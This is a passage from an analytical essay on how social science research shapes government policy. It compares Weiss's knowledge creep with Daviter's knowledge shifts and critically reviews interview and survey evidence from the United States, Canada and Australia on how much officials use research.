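Sabatier concluded that a single study rarely has a strong influence on a major decision. When one does, it is usually because a source whom all the participants respect has done an excellent job. More often, the coalitions use technical information to support their own positions or attack each other's.

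Daviter considers Sabatier's version conservative. Weiss's main claim was that research changes how officials understand a problem, and Daviter reads Sabatier as holding that evidence largely cannot change that understanding. This criticism is reasonable, but Sabatier did accept that findings can change what officials believe about the seriousness and causes of a problem.

His example of the airlines is a bigger difficulty. Economists criticized how much the government controlled the airline market, and how much the government should control a market is one of his own examples of a core belief. Sabatier could reply that officials on both sides wanted a good, cheap air service and regulation was only a means to it. But if a belief counts as secondary whenever evidence changes it, the theory can't be proved wrong. To test it, an investigator would have to sort the beliefs into core and secondary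 before looking at which ones changed. Sabatier acknowledged that early applications of his framework had raised questions about how he ranked beliefs and about his neglect of people's interests.

### Daviter's four kinds of use

Daviter's theory centers on interests, especially those of government departments. He thinks a fight over who controls an issue can bring research into policy, and that earlier writers were wrong to treat political conflict mainly as an obstacle to research.

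He starts from a table with two dimensions, adapted from a 1985 article by Whiteman. Knowledge can be concrete, like a specific result, or conceptual, like a way of understanding a problem. People can use either kind substantively, to work out what policy should be, or strategically, to get an advantage over someone else.

| | Substantive use | Strategic use |
|---|---|---|
| Concrete knowledge | Instrumental | Symbolic |
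| Conceptual knowledge | Enlightenment | Political |

Most of these categories are familiar. Instrumental and symbolic use mean roughly what they did before, and the health ministry's change of mind is an example of enlightenment.

Daviter adds a category he calls "political" use, in which people use knowledge to gain or challenge authority over an issue. He classes what Weiss called political use as symbolic. Suppose the industry ministry supervises AI companies. The cybersecurity agency could use the study of amateur hackers to redefine the release of a new model as a matter of national security, and argue that the agency should therefore oversee it.

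### Why organisations ignore what they don't want to know

Daviter then explains why departments don't simply learn from such research. Modern governments have far more information than anyone can read, so officials need some way to ignore most of it. Daviter quotes the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky's remark that "organizations exist to suppress information". Officials filter information partly by dividing up the work. A transport department looks for research on transport, judges it by its effects on traffic, and hires people who know about traffic.

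He also draws on David Dery, who argued that every organisation has its own rules about what counts as knowledge. Staff apply these rules when they investigate a question, but they don't use the findings to re-examine the rules. For example, a central bank that judges the economy by inflation can commission research on inflation for thirty years without asking whether it should pay more attention to unemployment. Because staff in such an organisation dismiss each piece of unwelcome evidence as irrelevant when it arrives, the evidence doesn't build up until it changes their minds.

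This directly challenges Weiss, who thought that accumulated evidence gradually changes how officials think. Daviter expects departments' views of a problem to differ from each other at any given time much more than any one department's view changes over the years. An investigator could test this by comparing twenty years of reports from two ministries on the same issue. A steady drift towards the research in each ministry's reports would favour Weiss, while Daviter would be favoured if the ministries kept their separate views until one of them lost responsibility for the issue.

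Daviter argues that unwelcome knowledge influences policy when somebody else has a reason to use it. Few important problems fit neatly into one department. Where responsibilities overlap, a rival can use research that the responsible department has been ignoring to argue that the issue is really a different kind of problem and therefore belongs elsewhere. If the rival wins, the government moves authority over the issue, and the new people in charge bring their own experts, statistics and assumptions. Daviter calls this a knowledge shift.

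Daviter connects it with punctuated equilibrium theory, according to which policies mostly change in small steps, with occasional large changes. The theory's main proponents, Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones, also thought that large policy changes tend to come with changes in who controls the policy. Daviter adds an explanation of the role research plays in this. Weiss wrote in 1976 that research is most likely to have an effect if it "disturbs few social arrangements and institutional interests". The reverse is true for a knowledge shift, because the research is useful to a rival precisely because it threatens the department in charge.

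### Homelessness and mental illness

Daviter briefly mentions research that links the risk of homelessness to mental illness. The same finding can have quite different effects in different governments.

Suppose a country treats homelessness as a shortage of money. Its social affairs department helps people with rent, while a separate health department runs psychiatric clinics. Then several studies find that people with serious mental illnesses are much more likely to lose their homes.

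If the result is knowledge creep, the social affairs department keeps the issue and slowly changes its approach. Somebody notices that many tenants lose their benefits because they are too ill to fill in the forms, so the department extends its deadlines. A few years later it hires nurses. After ten years its staff take it for granted that a missed appointment may be a symptom, though few of them could name a study that shows this.

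If the result is a knowledge shift, the health department takes the studies to the finance ministry. It argues that the government has spent years paying rent for people who needed treatment, and that the money should go to clinics and supported housing. It has no interest in helping the social affairs department learn. If the cabinet agrees, it moves the programme to the health department in the next budget. Doctors and nurses then run the programme and measure success by how many patients stay in treatment, and the old department's research on rents matters much less. All this might happen within a year, although the studies may have been available for ten.

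Daviter also considers a government in which a single, strongly hierarchical administration runs the whole sector. No rival has a reason to take up the research, and he expects staff to dismiss it as irrelevant, so there might not even be creep. This prediction is questionable, because doctors and benefits officers who work for the same administration may find it easier to learn from each other. In the comparison of Scottish and English drug agencies, for example, it helped to have research and policy staff in one place. The outcome probably depends a lot on whether the people at the top all come from the same profession.

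The example also shows that research can't settle some policy disputes. Mental illness can lead people to lose their homes, but losing a home can also make people ill. The health department has reason to emphasise the first effect and the social affairs department the second. Even if researchers measured both perfectly, the government would still have to decide whether to start with housing or treatment. Daviter accepts that analysis can't resolve such disputes, but says they still attract competing research.

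After the shift, the health department will ignore things too, perhaps including people who are healthy but can't afford the rent. Daviter rejects the common association between political use and endarkenment, because rivals bring up evidence that the responsible department would rather ignore. This argument is convincing while the contest lasts, but once one rival has won, the government may only have exchanged one partial view for another.

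### Where the theories are hard to tell apart

Daviter suggests that a shift is more likely where departments overlap and their boundaries are easy to challenge. If one branch of a public health system handles treatment and another handles prevention, for instance, research that favours prevention gives the second branch a strong argument for taking over money and responsibilities. An independent central bank is better protected from such challenges, so creep is more likely there. These ideas are plausible, but Daviter calls them tentative, and his article doesn't test them against historical cases.

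A test would not be easy, because Daviter expects both creep and shifts to be more common where authority is dispersed. He notes that Weiss also came to think that research has more effect in competitive, decentralised systems with many points of access. Evidence that such governments use more research would therefore support both Daviter and Weiss.

Political use can also be hard to distinguish from ordinary symbolic use. The health department may have wanted a bigger budget long before anyone studied homelessness, in which case the studies look like a convenient excuse. Daviter would say the studies still mattered if they helped move the programme. But then an investigator has to show that the department would have lost without them, which is hard because a department that wins a budget fight usually has other advantages, such as a popular minister.

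Speed alone doesn't show which theory explains a change of policy either, because a sudden change could be the last stage of creep. Suppose the social affairs department announces that it will offer psychiatric care to every homeless person. To find out why, one would look at what its staff had read and written over the previous ten years. Creep would be the better explanation if the department's assumptions had already changed and the same people stayed in charge.

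Sabatier summarises another explanation of sudden change, John Kingdon's theory that major reforms happen when a "window of opportunity" brings together a problem people recognise, a proposal specialists have prepared, and politicians who see an advantage in approving it. A dramatic finding could draw attention to the problem at the right moment and then look decisive, even if the proposal had been ready for years.

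If a single finding is decisive, we would expect the officials who changed their decision because of it to keep the authority to make the next one. A finding might instead start a fight over who should be in charge, and the new authority might then do something the finding doesn't directly support. That would be a knowledge shift triggered by a single study.

The table shows what each explanation predicts. The entries on how easy the influence is to trace are partly inferences, because Daviter says little about this for knowledge shifts.

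| | Speed | How easy it is to trace | Who holds authority afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge creep | Gradual, perhaps 5 to 10 years or more after the evidence becomes consistent | Difficult, because officials share the assumption but have forgotten the source | The same organisation, with different assumptions |
| Knowledge shift | Sudden, though the research may be years old | Easier, because rivals cite the research openly, but hard to separate from their other motives | A different organisation, with its own experts |
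| Decisive single finding | Soon after the finding appears | Easiest, because a specific decision changes in line with the finding | The same organisation, which has made a different decision |

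## What officials said in the interviews of the 1970s

Caplan's doubts about building more links and Weiss's account of knowledge creep both came largely from interviews with American officials in the 1970s. In both studies, most officials said social science mattered in government, but few could connect specific research to a specific policy.

### Caplan's federal executives

Caplan, Morrison and Stambaugh interviewed 204 senior federal executives for *The Use of Social Science Knowledge in Policy Decisions at the National Level* (1975). Routine matters accounted for about 90 percent of the uses of social science that the executives reported. Their agencies had produced or commissioned about three-quarters of the data used in these decisions.

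These figures support Caplan's view that routine decisions already have working links to research. The 90 percent figure is weaker evidence that research is less useful for large decisions, because most of an executive's decisions may be routine. Suppose an executive makes ninety routine decisions and ten large ones, and uses research in half of each. Forty-five of the fifty uses she reports, or 90 percent, will be routine, even though research was equally useful for both kinds of decision.

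The interviewers also asked whether the executives knew of major policies that had come from the social sciences. Eighty-two percent, or about 167 people, said they did, and they gave about 350 examples. They were confident that research lay behind these policies but could rarely say which research.

We would expect this under the enlightenment model, since officials who absorb an idea tend to forget where it came from. But an executive might also believe a programme came from social science because everyone in Washington says so. The 350 examples may also cover fewer than 350 policies, since the same anti-poverty programme would count as sixty examples if sixty executives named it.

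The 82 percent and 90 percent figures don't conflict, because they measure different things. An executive who uses research only to run her own office can still think that research shaped a famous law somebody else wrote.

Caplan and his colleagues also compared executives who used research with those who didn't. The executives' answers to questions about the gap between researchers and officials explained more of the difference between the two groups than anything else the team tried.

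This is probably the best early evidence for the two-communities theory, which otherwise relied a good deal on anecdote. But the predictor could still be weak, even if it was the best of several. Causation may also be reversed, because an executive who has found research helpful a few times will probably think better of researchers.

### Weiss's mental health officials

Weiss, Michael Bucuvalas and Laurie Bauman, then at Columbia University, interviewed 155 people in senior positions in mental health agencies, who also rated research reports. The federal officials were bureau chiefs, division directors or their superiors at the national institutes for mental health, drug abuse and alcoholism, or at the agency that oversaw them. The state officials held posts just below the head of mental health. The local officials ran mental health centres and hospitals, or services within them.

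Near the start, the interviewers asked the officials whether they consciously used social science research when they made decisions at work, and if so, how. Weiss and her colleagues sorted the answers into five groups.

| Answer | Share of officials |
|---|---|
| No, never | 11% |
| Not consciously | 22% |
| Yes, but described no use | 10% |
| Yes, and described general uses | 50% |
| Yes, and described specific uses | 7% |

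One state official among the 11 percent who rejected research called it "garbage". A federal official thought that psychology, sociology and anthropology had turned up many useful things, but very little that would help the director of a programme like his make a better decision.

The officials who answered "not consciously" mostly objected to the word "consciously". They read research and assumed that it affected what they did, but they didn't consult it when a particular problem came up. One said that what you read "becomes a part of your experience". Others said they used research "constantly" or "all the time", but couldn't give an example. They may have absorbed research more thoroughly than the others, or they may have had nothing to report.

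Half the sample described general uses. Some officials used figures on income and population to plan services for an area. Others looked at which treatments had worked in other states, or read research to keep up with their profession. One had used studies to write a comprehensive plan, because writing plans was his office's main job and plans were supposed to contain research. Weiss considered this a ritual use and said few officials mentioned anything like it. A psychiatrist had read an article in *Science* about the consequences of psychiatric labels and was aware that a label sometimes harmed the patient.

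Weiss wanted the most specific answers to name both a research conclusion and a decision it had affected. A federal official came closest. He said his institute had put more emphasis on outpatient care because its data showed that most alcoholics could be treated as outpatients. He also mentioned evaluations showing that much of the benefit of treatment could be lost without aftercare, which hospitals now had to provide to be accredited.

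The director of a local clinic was worried that only about 35 percent of the people who applied for treatment continued with it. He searched the literature for ways to improve the first meetings with patients, and said he found some valuable papers. He didn't say what was in them, so even one of the best examples in the study lacks the research finding. The interviewers had pressed people for details so hard that Weiss described it as "verging on nagging".

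The line between general and specific uses is not very sharp. One state official said that when people proposed building more institutions, he told them research had shown that "these kids don't need institutions". Weiss discusses this answer with the general uses, but another reader might have counted it as specific, because it includes both a finding and the decision the finding bears on.

The hypothetical officials from earlier would fall into different groups. The cybersecurity official, who required thirty days' notice after reading the study of amateur hackers, would belong to the 7 percent. The health official, who picked up the same finding from a newspaper and a colleague, would probably say "not consciously", or even "never" if she didn't think of the newspaper story as research.

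### From 7 percent to 89 percent

Weiss complained in the preface to her 1980 book on the subject that most earlier discussions had failed because the words "utilization", "research" and "decision-making" were ambiguous (quoted in Social Science Space's *Diving Into OSTP's 'Blueprint' for Using Social and Behavioral Science in Policy*, 2024). In her own data, much depends on what "utilization" means.

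The share of the 155 officials who used research depends on what counts as use. Seven percent described a specific use, and another 50 percent described general uses, for a total of 57 percent. Including those who said yes without describing a use adds 10 percent, and including those who thought research influenced them without their being conscious of it adds another 22 percent.

| Who counts as a user | Calculation | Share | Officials, out of 155 |
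|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone who described a specific use | 7 | 7% | about 11 |
| Anyone who described any use | 7 + 50 | 57% | about 88 |
| Anyone who said yes | 57 + 10 | 67% | about 104 |
| Anyone who didn't say "never" | 67 + 22 | 89% | about 138 |

Only 11 percent of officials said they never used research, but 93 percent could not describe a specific use. A senator who wants to cut the research budget and the head of a research institute who wants to defend it could therefore both cite the interviews truthfully.

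The right definition of use depends on the question. For instrumental use, the relevant figure is 7 percent, which may be too high because Weiss's team did not require the study to have changed the decision. Weiss remarked that such a requirement, which Landry and colleagues later adopted, would make instances of use even rarer.

The 57 percent figure is a reasonable estimate of the share of officials who got something from research that they could describe. The 89 percent figure is much weaker evidence, because 32 of its 89 points come from officials who described no use. They may have been right that research had shaped their thinking, but an investigator could not check this from their answers.

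All these figures are shares of officials, so they don't show how often research affected decisions. An official who used one study in ten years counts the same as one who used a study every week.

The interviewers also asked the officials to name a study they had found useful in their work, and 72 percent did so. Thirty-nine percent gave a full reference, and another 33 percent left out the author, title, or journal or publisher. This question was easier than the one that produced the 7 percent figure, because an official could name a study without saying what it had changed. Weiss reported that some officials simply picked a title from memory or off the bookshelf. Many objected that they couldn't single out one study.

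### When officials went looking for research

After roughly two hours of discussing research, the interviewers asked the officials whether they ever looked for it when considering alternative policies or programmes. Seventy-nine percent said they or their staff sometimes did. The other 21 percent said they never or almost never did, because they thought the research was irrelevant or untrustworthy or because they had no time.

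More officials said they sometimes looked for research (79 percent) than had said they consciously used it (67 percent). If nearly everybody answered both questions, at least 12 percent said they looked for research after not saying they used it. Weiss suggested that officials had not yet thought about the subject when they were asked about using research, and that searching for something is easier to picture than using it. Another possibility is that, after two hours of discussing research with an interviewer from a university project, some officials may have felt awkward saying they never looked for any.

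Twenty-one percent of the officials hardly ever looked for research, but only 11 percent said they never used it. So at least 10 percent rarely looked for research but thought it affected their work, or might do so. Knowledge creep would produce this pattern, but so would officials overstating their use of research out of politeness.

The officials mostly described four occasions on which they looked for research.

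Officials looked for research when they entered a new field. An official who had run outpatient clinics for years could rely on experience, but before starting an unfamiliar kind of programme might ask the staff for a report on what others had learned. Officials also looked for research before decisions that would be expensive or hard to reverse, which one of them described as "the ones you lie awake nights on". They asked many people for their opinions on these decisions as well.

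Officials also looked for research to pass on when they were asked for advice on a subject they didn't know enough about. Federal officials advised the states and other federal agencies, and state officials advised local agencies. A study could therefore affect a local clinic even if nobody there had read it.

Finally, officials looked for research when they expected somebody to challenge their judgment. Fifteen percent of the sample mentioned this, often in connection with budgets. One federal official said, "The one time where I give a damn about references is Congressional."

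The second of these occasions is hard to reconcile with Caplan's results, since his executives reported using research mostly for routine matters. The discrepancy may arise partly because large decisions are rare. Officials may also search hard for research before a large decision, find nothing that fits it, and decide on other grounds. A decision that is large for the head of a mental health centre may also be small for a federal department.

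The fourth occasion is symbolic use, and 15 percent probably underestimates how common it was, because people are likely to be more willing to say that research informed them than that they used it as ammunition. The National Research Council agrees with William Gormley, a scholar of public policy, that officials who use scientific information are more likely to be justifying an opinion they already hold than forming a new one.

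Symbolic use can also follow from an honest attempt to learn. One federal official said he read others' findings to clear up his own thinking before he took a position. Once he had a position to promote, he would "scurry around and find all the articles for it". An interviewer would have recorded conceptual use in the first week and symbolic use a month later. Weiss thought research had become a common language for arguments between agencies and legislatures, and that using it might subtly change people's positions. That may be true, but it would be hard to show from interviews with people who had already chosen their side.

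### Officials who said they made no decisions

In the trial interviews, Weiss's team asked people what kinds of decisions they made in their jobs. The question made so many of them uncomfortable that the team asked instead about the main functions of the job. Only the question about conscious use of research still mentioned decisions, and some officials objected even to that, including one who said that he decided whether to answer letters.

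The officials had large budgets and staffs, but they told interviewers that others made the real decisions. Federal officials said Congress passed the laws and set the budgets, while they themselves only wrote the guidelines and passed the money on to agencies that made the real decisions about services. State officials saw themselves as a conduit for money that came with federal and state conditions. By the time the money reached local agencies, it had so many rules attached that their directors felt they had little left to decide.

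Junior and senior officials alike were more aware of other people's power than of their own. Junior officials sent proposals upwards, saw nothing happen for months and lost track of how their ideas had affected the result. Those at the top received agreements that many offices had already negotiated, and felt that they were merely approving them.

This modesty can be convenient, because a federal official who believes that Congress decides everything doesn't have to take the blame when a programme fails. But Weiss's explanation doesn't depend on the officials being right about who held power, because an official who doesn't think of something as a decision cannot say which research influenced it.

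So the 7 percent could be too low as well as too high. Weiss quoted the management writer Chester Barnard on an order to move two telephone poles across a street. He estimated that carrying out the order took perhaps 10,000 decisions by 100 men, who would afterwards remember no more than half a dozen of those decisions. Barnard did not measure this, but if officials forget their decisions at anything like this rate, they will also forget cases in which a report settled a small question. A clinic director might have changed the wording of an appointment letter because of a study and never thought of it again.

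### How far to trust the answers

Interviewees are often polite, and people asked whether research is useful can easily guess which answer would be welcome. Weiss wrote that the answers were so positive that she and her colleagues became suspicious. She found the answers credible because the officials seemed honest to her and described in detail how they used research.

The descriptions are a good reason to believe the 57 percent who gave them. The 32 percent who described no use could most easily have been answering out of politeness, and for them her case depends on her impression of the whole interview, which readers of the article can't check. But some officials evidently felt free to tell an interviewer that research was worthless, so the pressure to be polite can't have been overwhelming.

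Researchers can measure exaggeration when they have a record to compare with the answers. In 2014, about 56 percent of the Swiss federal legislators who answered a survey said they had formally requested a policy evaluation in the previous four years. Parliamentary records showed such requests from only 32 percent of those who took part, although a keyword search of the records may have missed some. If Weiss's officials had exaggerated in the same proportion, her 57 percent would fall to about 33. There is no particular reason to think the proportion was the same, because legislators depend more on their public image than clinic directors do. But the example shows that the error could be large, and there is no comparable record of what an official had in mind when she wrote a memo.

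Both studies also used the term "social science" loosely. An official could count as a user for planning a health centre with population figures or for changing his view of psychiatric diagnosis. Readers who think of social science as theories and experiments will find the rates of use too high. Officials may also have left out research that they no longer recognised as research.

The choice of officials matters too. Mental health agencies employed many people with professional training, and the government paid for a lot of research in the field, so officials who dealt with roads or customs might have given quite different answers. Neither study focused on legislators, who had the final say over many of the policies in question.

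Even honest and accurate officials could not have told the interviewers how much research changed policy. One federal official, for example, said that data on alcoholics had led his institute to emphasise outpatient care. He knew about the data and the change, but he couldn't observe what his institute would have done without the data. Outpatient care is usually cheaper than a hospital bed, so the institute might have moved in the same direction to save money. It might also have collected the data because its staff already favoured outpatient care.

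To find out, an investigator would need the institute's budgets and internal memos from before and after the data arrived. If spending began to shift two years earlier, the data was probably used mainly to justify the change. If staff had argued for hospital beds until the data arrived and then changed their minds, the official's story would be much more convincing.

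## Ratings of research reports and surveys of officials

The mental health officials in Weiss's study found it hard to remember which research had affected their work. Her team also had them read summaries of real studies and judge how useful each would be, a task that didn't depend on memory. Later investigators sent questionnaires to several thousand professors and officials in Canada, Australia and the United States. The results suggest that researchers and officials broadly agree about what good research looks like, and that any gap between them has more to do with time, rewards and the organisations they work in than with different standards.

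### Truth tests and utility tests

For "Truth Tests and Utility Tests" (1980), Weiss and Bucuvalas chose fifty real research reports on mental health and gave the officials summaries to read. The officials rated the reports on a long list of characteristics and on how useful they would be. Weiss and Bucuvalas then checked which characteristics went with high usefulness ratings. This way, they didn't have to rely on officials' own accounts of what they valued in research, which is an advantage because most people will say they value sound methods if an interviewer asks.

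Many of the characteristics overlapped, so Weiss and Bucuvalas used factor analysis, a statistical technique that groups ratings that rise and fall together. If officials who call a report objective also tend to call it technically competent, for example, the technique treats both ratings as signs of one underlying judgment about quality. The analysis reduced the list to five such judgments. One was whether the report was relevant to the official's own work. They sorted the other four into two tests. Officials apply a truth test to decide whether they can trust a report, and a utility test to decide whether it gives them any direction.

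| Test | What officials judge | What an official might ask about the study of amateur hackers |
|---|---|---|
| Truth | Research quality | Did the team choose its hundred people and its software fairly? |
| Truth | Conformity to expectations | Does this fit what I know about real attacks? |
| Utility | Action orientation | Does it point to something my agency could change? |
| Utility | Challenge to the status quo | Does it suggest that our present policy is wrong? |

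Reports that scored well on any of these judgments tended to be rated more useful, but research quality mattered more when the findings surprised the official. For example, a health official who has always thought that hacking takes rare skill will look closely at the university team's methods, and might notice that the software was unusually easy to attack. A colleague who already believes that any teenager can break into a hospital's systems may read the same page without checking the methods.

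Some of this is reasonable, since a result that contradicts everything else a person knows is more likely to be a mistake. But it also means officials accept flawed research most easily when its findings match what they already believe. That would help explain how endarkenment happens even among people who care about methods.

In the utility test, practical recommendations and a challenge to the agency's whole approach could each partly make up for the lack of the other. Finding a report useful for its recommendations roughly corresponds to instrumental use, and finding it useful for its challenge roughly corresponds to conceptual use. The officials saw value in research that gave them nothing to carry out, which is good evidence for the enlightenment model.

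The officials also rated reports that challenged existing policy as more useful, other things being equal. This result counts against Weiss's own view in 1976 that research was most likely to have an effect if it disturbed little. The same officials preferred findings that fitted their expectations, and the two preferences are compatible because an official can disagree with her agency's policy. Suppose a clinic director has thought for years that long hospital stays do patients little good, while her state keeps building hospitals. A report that confirms her opinion also challenges the state's policy, and she would probably find it very useful.

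It is less certain that she would act on the report. She risks little by agreeing in an interview that a policy is misguided, but at work she would have to defend the report to the people who designed the policy. She would also have to come across it, whereas the interviewers had handed it to her. If Daviter is right that departments filter out unwelcome knowledge, officials may be least likely to see the reports they rated highly for challenging the status quo.

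The ratings may also have influenced each other. An official who likes a report's conclusion might rate it highly for both quality and usefulness, which would make it look as though the quality had made the report useful. A cleaner test would give half the officials a version with the same conclusion but a weaker method. Without such a test, ratings are better evidence of which reports officials prefer than of why, and they are weak evidence of which reports officials would later use.

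### The same judgments from researchers

In *Social scientists and decision makers look at the usefulness of mental health research*, Janet Weiss and Carol Weiss (1981) compared the 155 officials with 100 social scientists. The two groups judged research, and its connection with policy, in much the same ways, although the social scientists had expected the groups to differ. If researchers and officials had different values, they should have disagreed about which research is useful.

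This finding contradicts one part of the two-communities theory as usually described, that researchers care whether a study is true and officials care whether it is convenient. Both groups cared about both. The social scientists' mistaken expectation could also do some harm. A professor who assumes that officials only want support for their existing policies might not send them a finding that challenges those policies, although the ratings suggest the officials would have liked to see it.

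The two groups were fairly likely to agree, though. According to the notes of Carol Weiss's MIT talk, from MIT OpenCourseWare, the researchers had studied mental health with money from the National Institute of Mental Health, a federal agency. They had already proposed work that the government wanted to pay for, and many of the officials had professional training in the same field. Researchers and officials from more distant fields, such as a theoretical sociologist and a highway commissioner, might have had less in common.

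Shared standards also don't remove the other differences Caplan described. The economist and the deputy minister could agree that her paper on wage subsidies is excellent, but he would still need an answer before the summer.

### How far Canadian professors' research got

In January 1998, Landry and colleagues sent a questionnaire to 3,252 social scientists at fifty-five Canadian universities, in departments ranging from anthropology and economics to social work. They received 1,229 usable replies, or 38 percent. Respondents rated how often their research from the previous five years had reached each of the six stages on the ladder of utilization, from "never" to "always". Landry and colleagues counted a stage as reached if the answer was at least "sometimes".

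| Stage | Scholars who reached it | Share of all 1,229 | Share of those who reached the stage before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transmission: sent results to practitioners | 868 | 71% | – |
| Cognition: practitioners read and understood them | 800 | 65% | 92% |
| Reference: practitioners cited them | 630 | 51% | 79% |
| Effort: practitioners tried to adopt them | 534 | 43% | 85% |
| Influence: they influenced a decision | 460 | 37% | 86% |
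| Application: practitioners applied them | 412 | 34% | 90% |

More scholars fell short at the first stage, sending results to practitioners, than at any later one. Of the 817 who did not reach the top stage, 361 had rarely or never sent their results to practitioners, so officials had little or no chance to consider them. Landry and his co-authors point to the rules of the Canadian research councils, which reimbursed the costs of reaching other scholars more readily than those of reaching anyone else. The councils also gave little weight to use outside academia when judging grant applications. These rules support the two-communities theory's claim about rewards.

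A success rate of one in three is much higher than the 7 percent of Weiss's officials who could describe a specific use, but the two figures measure different things. The Canadian scholars were judging their own work, an answer of "sometimes" counted as success, and "practitioners" could include a social worker in a local clinic as well as a minister's adviser. Scholars whose research had not been used may also have been less likely to respond. If none of the roughly 2,000 people who sent no usable reply had reached the top stage, the success rate would fall to 13 percent.

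The ladder also leaves out knowledge creep. Suppose a sociologist never writes to an official, but a newspaper picks up her idea and it gradually becomes common sense in three ministries. She would count among the 29 percent who failed at the first stage, and she might not know about the influence.

Landry and his co-authors then looked for what predicted success at each stage. The best predictor was the users' context, their term for whether the scholar thought practitioners found the research pertinent, credible and timely. It predicted success at each of the first five stages. Funding from outside the university predicted success at the first four, though more weakly. Scholars who said they had designed their projects around users' needs were no more likely to succeed at any stage.

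The results for links between researchers and practitioners matter most for the two-communities theory, because links are the usual remedy for the gap it describes. Links included personal contacts, seats on committees and sending reports to organisations outside the university. Scholars with more links were more likely to transmit their results, and practitioners were somewhat more likely to understand those results. Links made no detectable difference at later stages. The effect was modest even at the first stage, where a 10 percent increase in the index of links went with a 1.4 percent increase in the likelihood of transmission, compared with 5.5 percent for the users' context.

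This fits Caplan's doubts about building more links but doesn't confirm them. The analysis of the later stages included only scholars who had already got that far, and most of them probably had decent links. It also covered fewer people, 378 at the last stage compared with 903 at the first, so a small effect would have been harder to detect.

The strong result for the users' context is suspect too, because it relies on the scholars' own impressions. If a ministry has adopted a professor's recommendations, the professor is likely to remember it as receptive. It is also strange that users' receptiveness is so strongly linked to transmission, since transmission is something the scholar does. Perhaps scholars mostly send their work to people they expect to welcome it.

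### What officials tick on a questionnaire

Three years later, the Canadian team published *New Evidence on Instrumental, Conceptual, and Symbolic Utilization of University Research* (Amara, Ouimet and Landry, 2004), a survey based on answers from 833 government officials. Instrumental, conceptual and symbolic use all played a significant part in the agencies' work at the same time. This supports the three categories but doesn't show whether conceptual use is the main one, as Weiss believed.

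The amount of use varied widely between policy areas, and each kind of use had its own predictors. Both findings are reasons to be careful with Weiss's figures, which all come from mental health. They also cast some doubt on general advice about "increasing research use". Something that helps officials apply a study to a decision may do little to change how they understand a problem.

In a survey of American education leaders by the National Center for Research in Policy and Practice, instrumental use was the most commonly reported kind of research use, contrary to Weiss's view. Many respondents helped to design training for teachers and administrators or decided which programmes to fund. The vast majority of those who did said that research informed their decisions frequently or all the time.

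Some of the difference from Weiss's 7 percent may be real. Federal law attaches evidence requirements to some school funding, so education leaders may have more reason to consult research than clinic heads did in the 1970s. Their use of research would then be partly imposed.

But the form of the question probably matters more. Weiss's officials had to come up with their own examples, while the education leaders chose an answer from a list and didn't have to name the research. The Center counted research as instrumental if it guided or informed a specific decision, even if it didn't change that decision. A list also prompts respondents, which may bring out real cases that an open question would miss but makes exaggeration easier too.

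Closed questions may favour instrumental use over conceptual use. An official who has just chosen a reading programme can easily remember that she had a study in front of her. To report conceptual use, she has to notice that her view of reading has changed over the past few years and know that research changed it. According to the enlightenment model, people tend to forget that research was the source.

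Closed questions work well for comparing groups because investigators can ask thousands of people the same thing. If everyone exaggerates by about the same amount, the differences between agencies or professions are still meaningful, but the comparison fails if some groups exaggerate more than others.

An experiment inside a questionnaire can get around some of these problems. *Does social science inform foreign policy* surveyed American officials who worked on national security, trade and international development. The officials said they frequently engaged with academic ideas, but there is reason to doubt such self-reports. The survey also used experiments to test whether academic consensus affects officials' opinions. In this kind of experiment, randomly chosen officials learn what most scholars think before giving their own opinion, and the others don't. If the two groups' answers differ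 by more than chance would explain, the information must have caused the difference.

The officials' views shifted in response to scholarly findings. This is closer to direct observation of conceptual use than the interviews of the 1970s, because nobody had to remember where an idea came from. It differs from knowledge creep, though, because the officials received a clear statement of the consensus from the researchers and answered within minutes. In ordinary life, they might hear only part of it from a lobbyist and later forget it.

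### One Australian survey and two conclusions

Between 2010 and 2013, a University of Queensland team carried out what was then the largest Australian study of research use in government. The team surveyed 2,084 officials in federal and state agencies whose responsibilities included human services. It also held 126 in-depth interviews with public servants and asked academics for their views.

In *Are policy-makers interested in academic research?*, Ferguson, Head and colleagues (2014) report that officials valued academic research and thought it relevant, but that most did not use it when they made policy. They frequently consulted colleagues and other agencies instead. Only 16 percent said that university research had regularly influenced changes in their unit's policies. This figure covers only regular influence, so some of the other 84 percent may have worked in units where research occasionally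 changed a policy.

The academics rated the impact of their research higher than the officials did. Vanity may explain some of this, but both groups could also be right. Suppose there are a thousand government units, and each of a hundred professors influences a different one. Every professor can then truthfully claim to have changed policy, even though no professor has influenced the other 900 units.

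Officials mainly complained that academic research wasn't available when they needed it, was hard to obtain, or came in a form they couldn't easily use. Almost half agreed that academics made too little effort to contact them and didn't know how to explain their work. The academics more or less agreed. They prioritized refereed journal articles over other ways of presenting research, and said that universities and funders did not adequately reward them for reaching other audiences. Building a relationship with an agency took a lot of time, which could be wasted because staff often changed jobs.

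Ferguson and her co-authors concluded that agencies and universities have very different cultures, incentives and expertise, which is close to what Caplan wrote in 1979. But Newman and colleagues, two of whom were also on Ferguson's team, used the same survey to argue that the two-communities idea "may be misleading and flawed", stressing that some officials valued and used academic research more than others.

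Newman (2014), in *Revisiting the 'Two Communities' Metaphor of Research Utilisation*, looked at these officials' backgrounds. The sizeable minority who claimed to use academic research in their policy work were more likely than the others to have a postgraduate degree and to have worked in a university. Newman concluded that the two-communities metaphor was inaccurate because so many officials had a good deal in common with academics.

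His results can just as well support the theory, which implies that officials who resemble researchers will use more research. His figures do rule out the idea that nobody moves between the two communities.

Wingens's theory implies that researchers who join a ministry soon use research much as their colleagues do. In the survey, former university staff still said they used it more than their colleagues did. This is only weak evidence against Wingens, because they may have used research in the same way as their colleagues, only more often.

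There are other explanations for Newman's profile. People who enjoy research are more likely to take a second degree, and agencies may give them the jobs that require research. People with doctorates may also be more embarrassed to admit in a university survey that they don't read research, and this kind of uneven exaggeration makes closed questions misleading. Comparing officials who do the same job in the same office would control for the difference in jobs but not for the embarrassment.

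Other articles from the project put more weight on the workplace. Adrian Cherney and his co-authors, in a 2015 article summarised in the Life Course Centre's *Program 1*, accepted that academics could communicate better, but found that a unit's culture and information infrastructure also play a large part in how much research its staff take up. Newman and two of his co-authors argued that gaps in the abilities of staff and organisations can leave a public service "structurally unprepared" for academic research. Contact with academics will only help a little if officials can't get access to journals or follow the statistics.

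On this evidence, the two-communities theory is about half right. Researchers and officials do face different deadlines and rewards, and in Australia both groups said so. Officials with ties to research also report using more of it. But there is little sign that the two groups disagree about what makes research good, and the Canadian results give little reason to expect that links between them would increase the use of research much on their own. The surveys also don't show how much culture would matter among officials with the same job, deadlines and access to journals.

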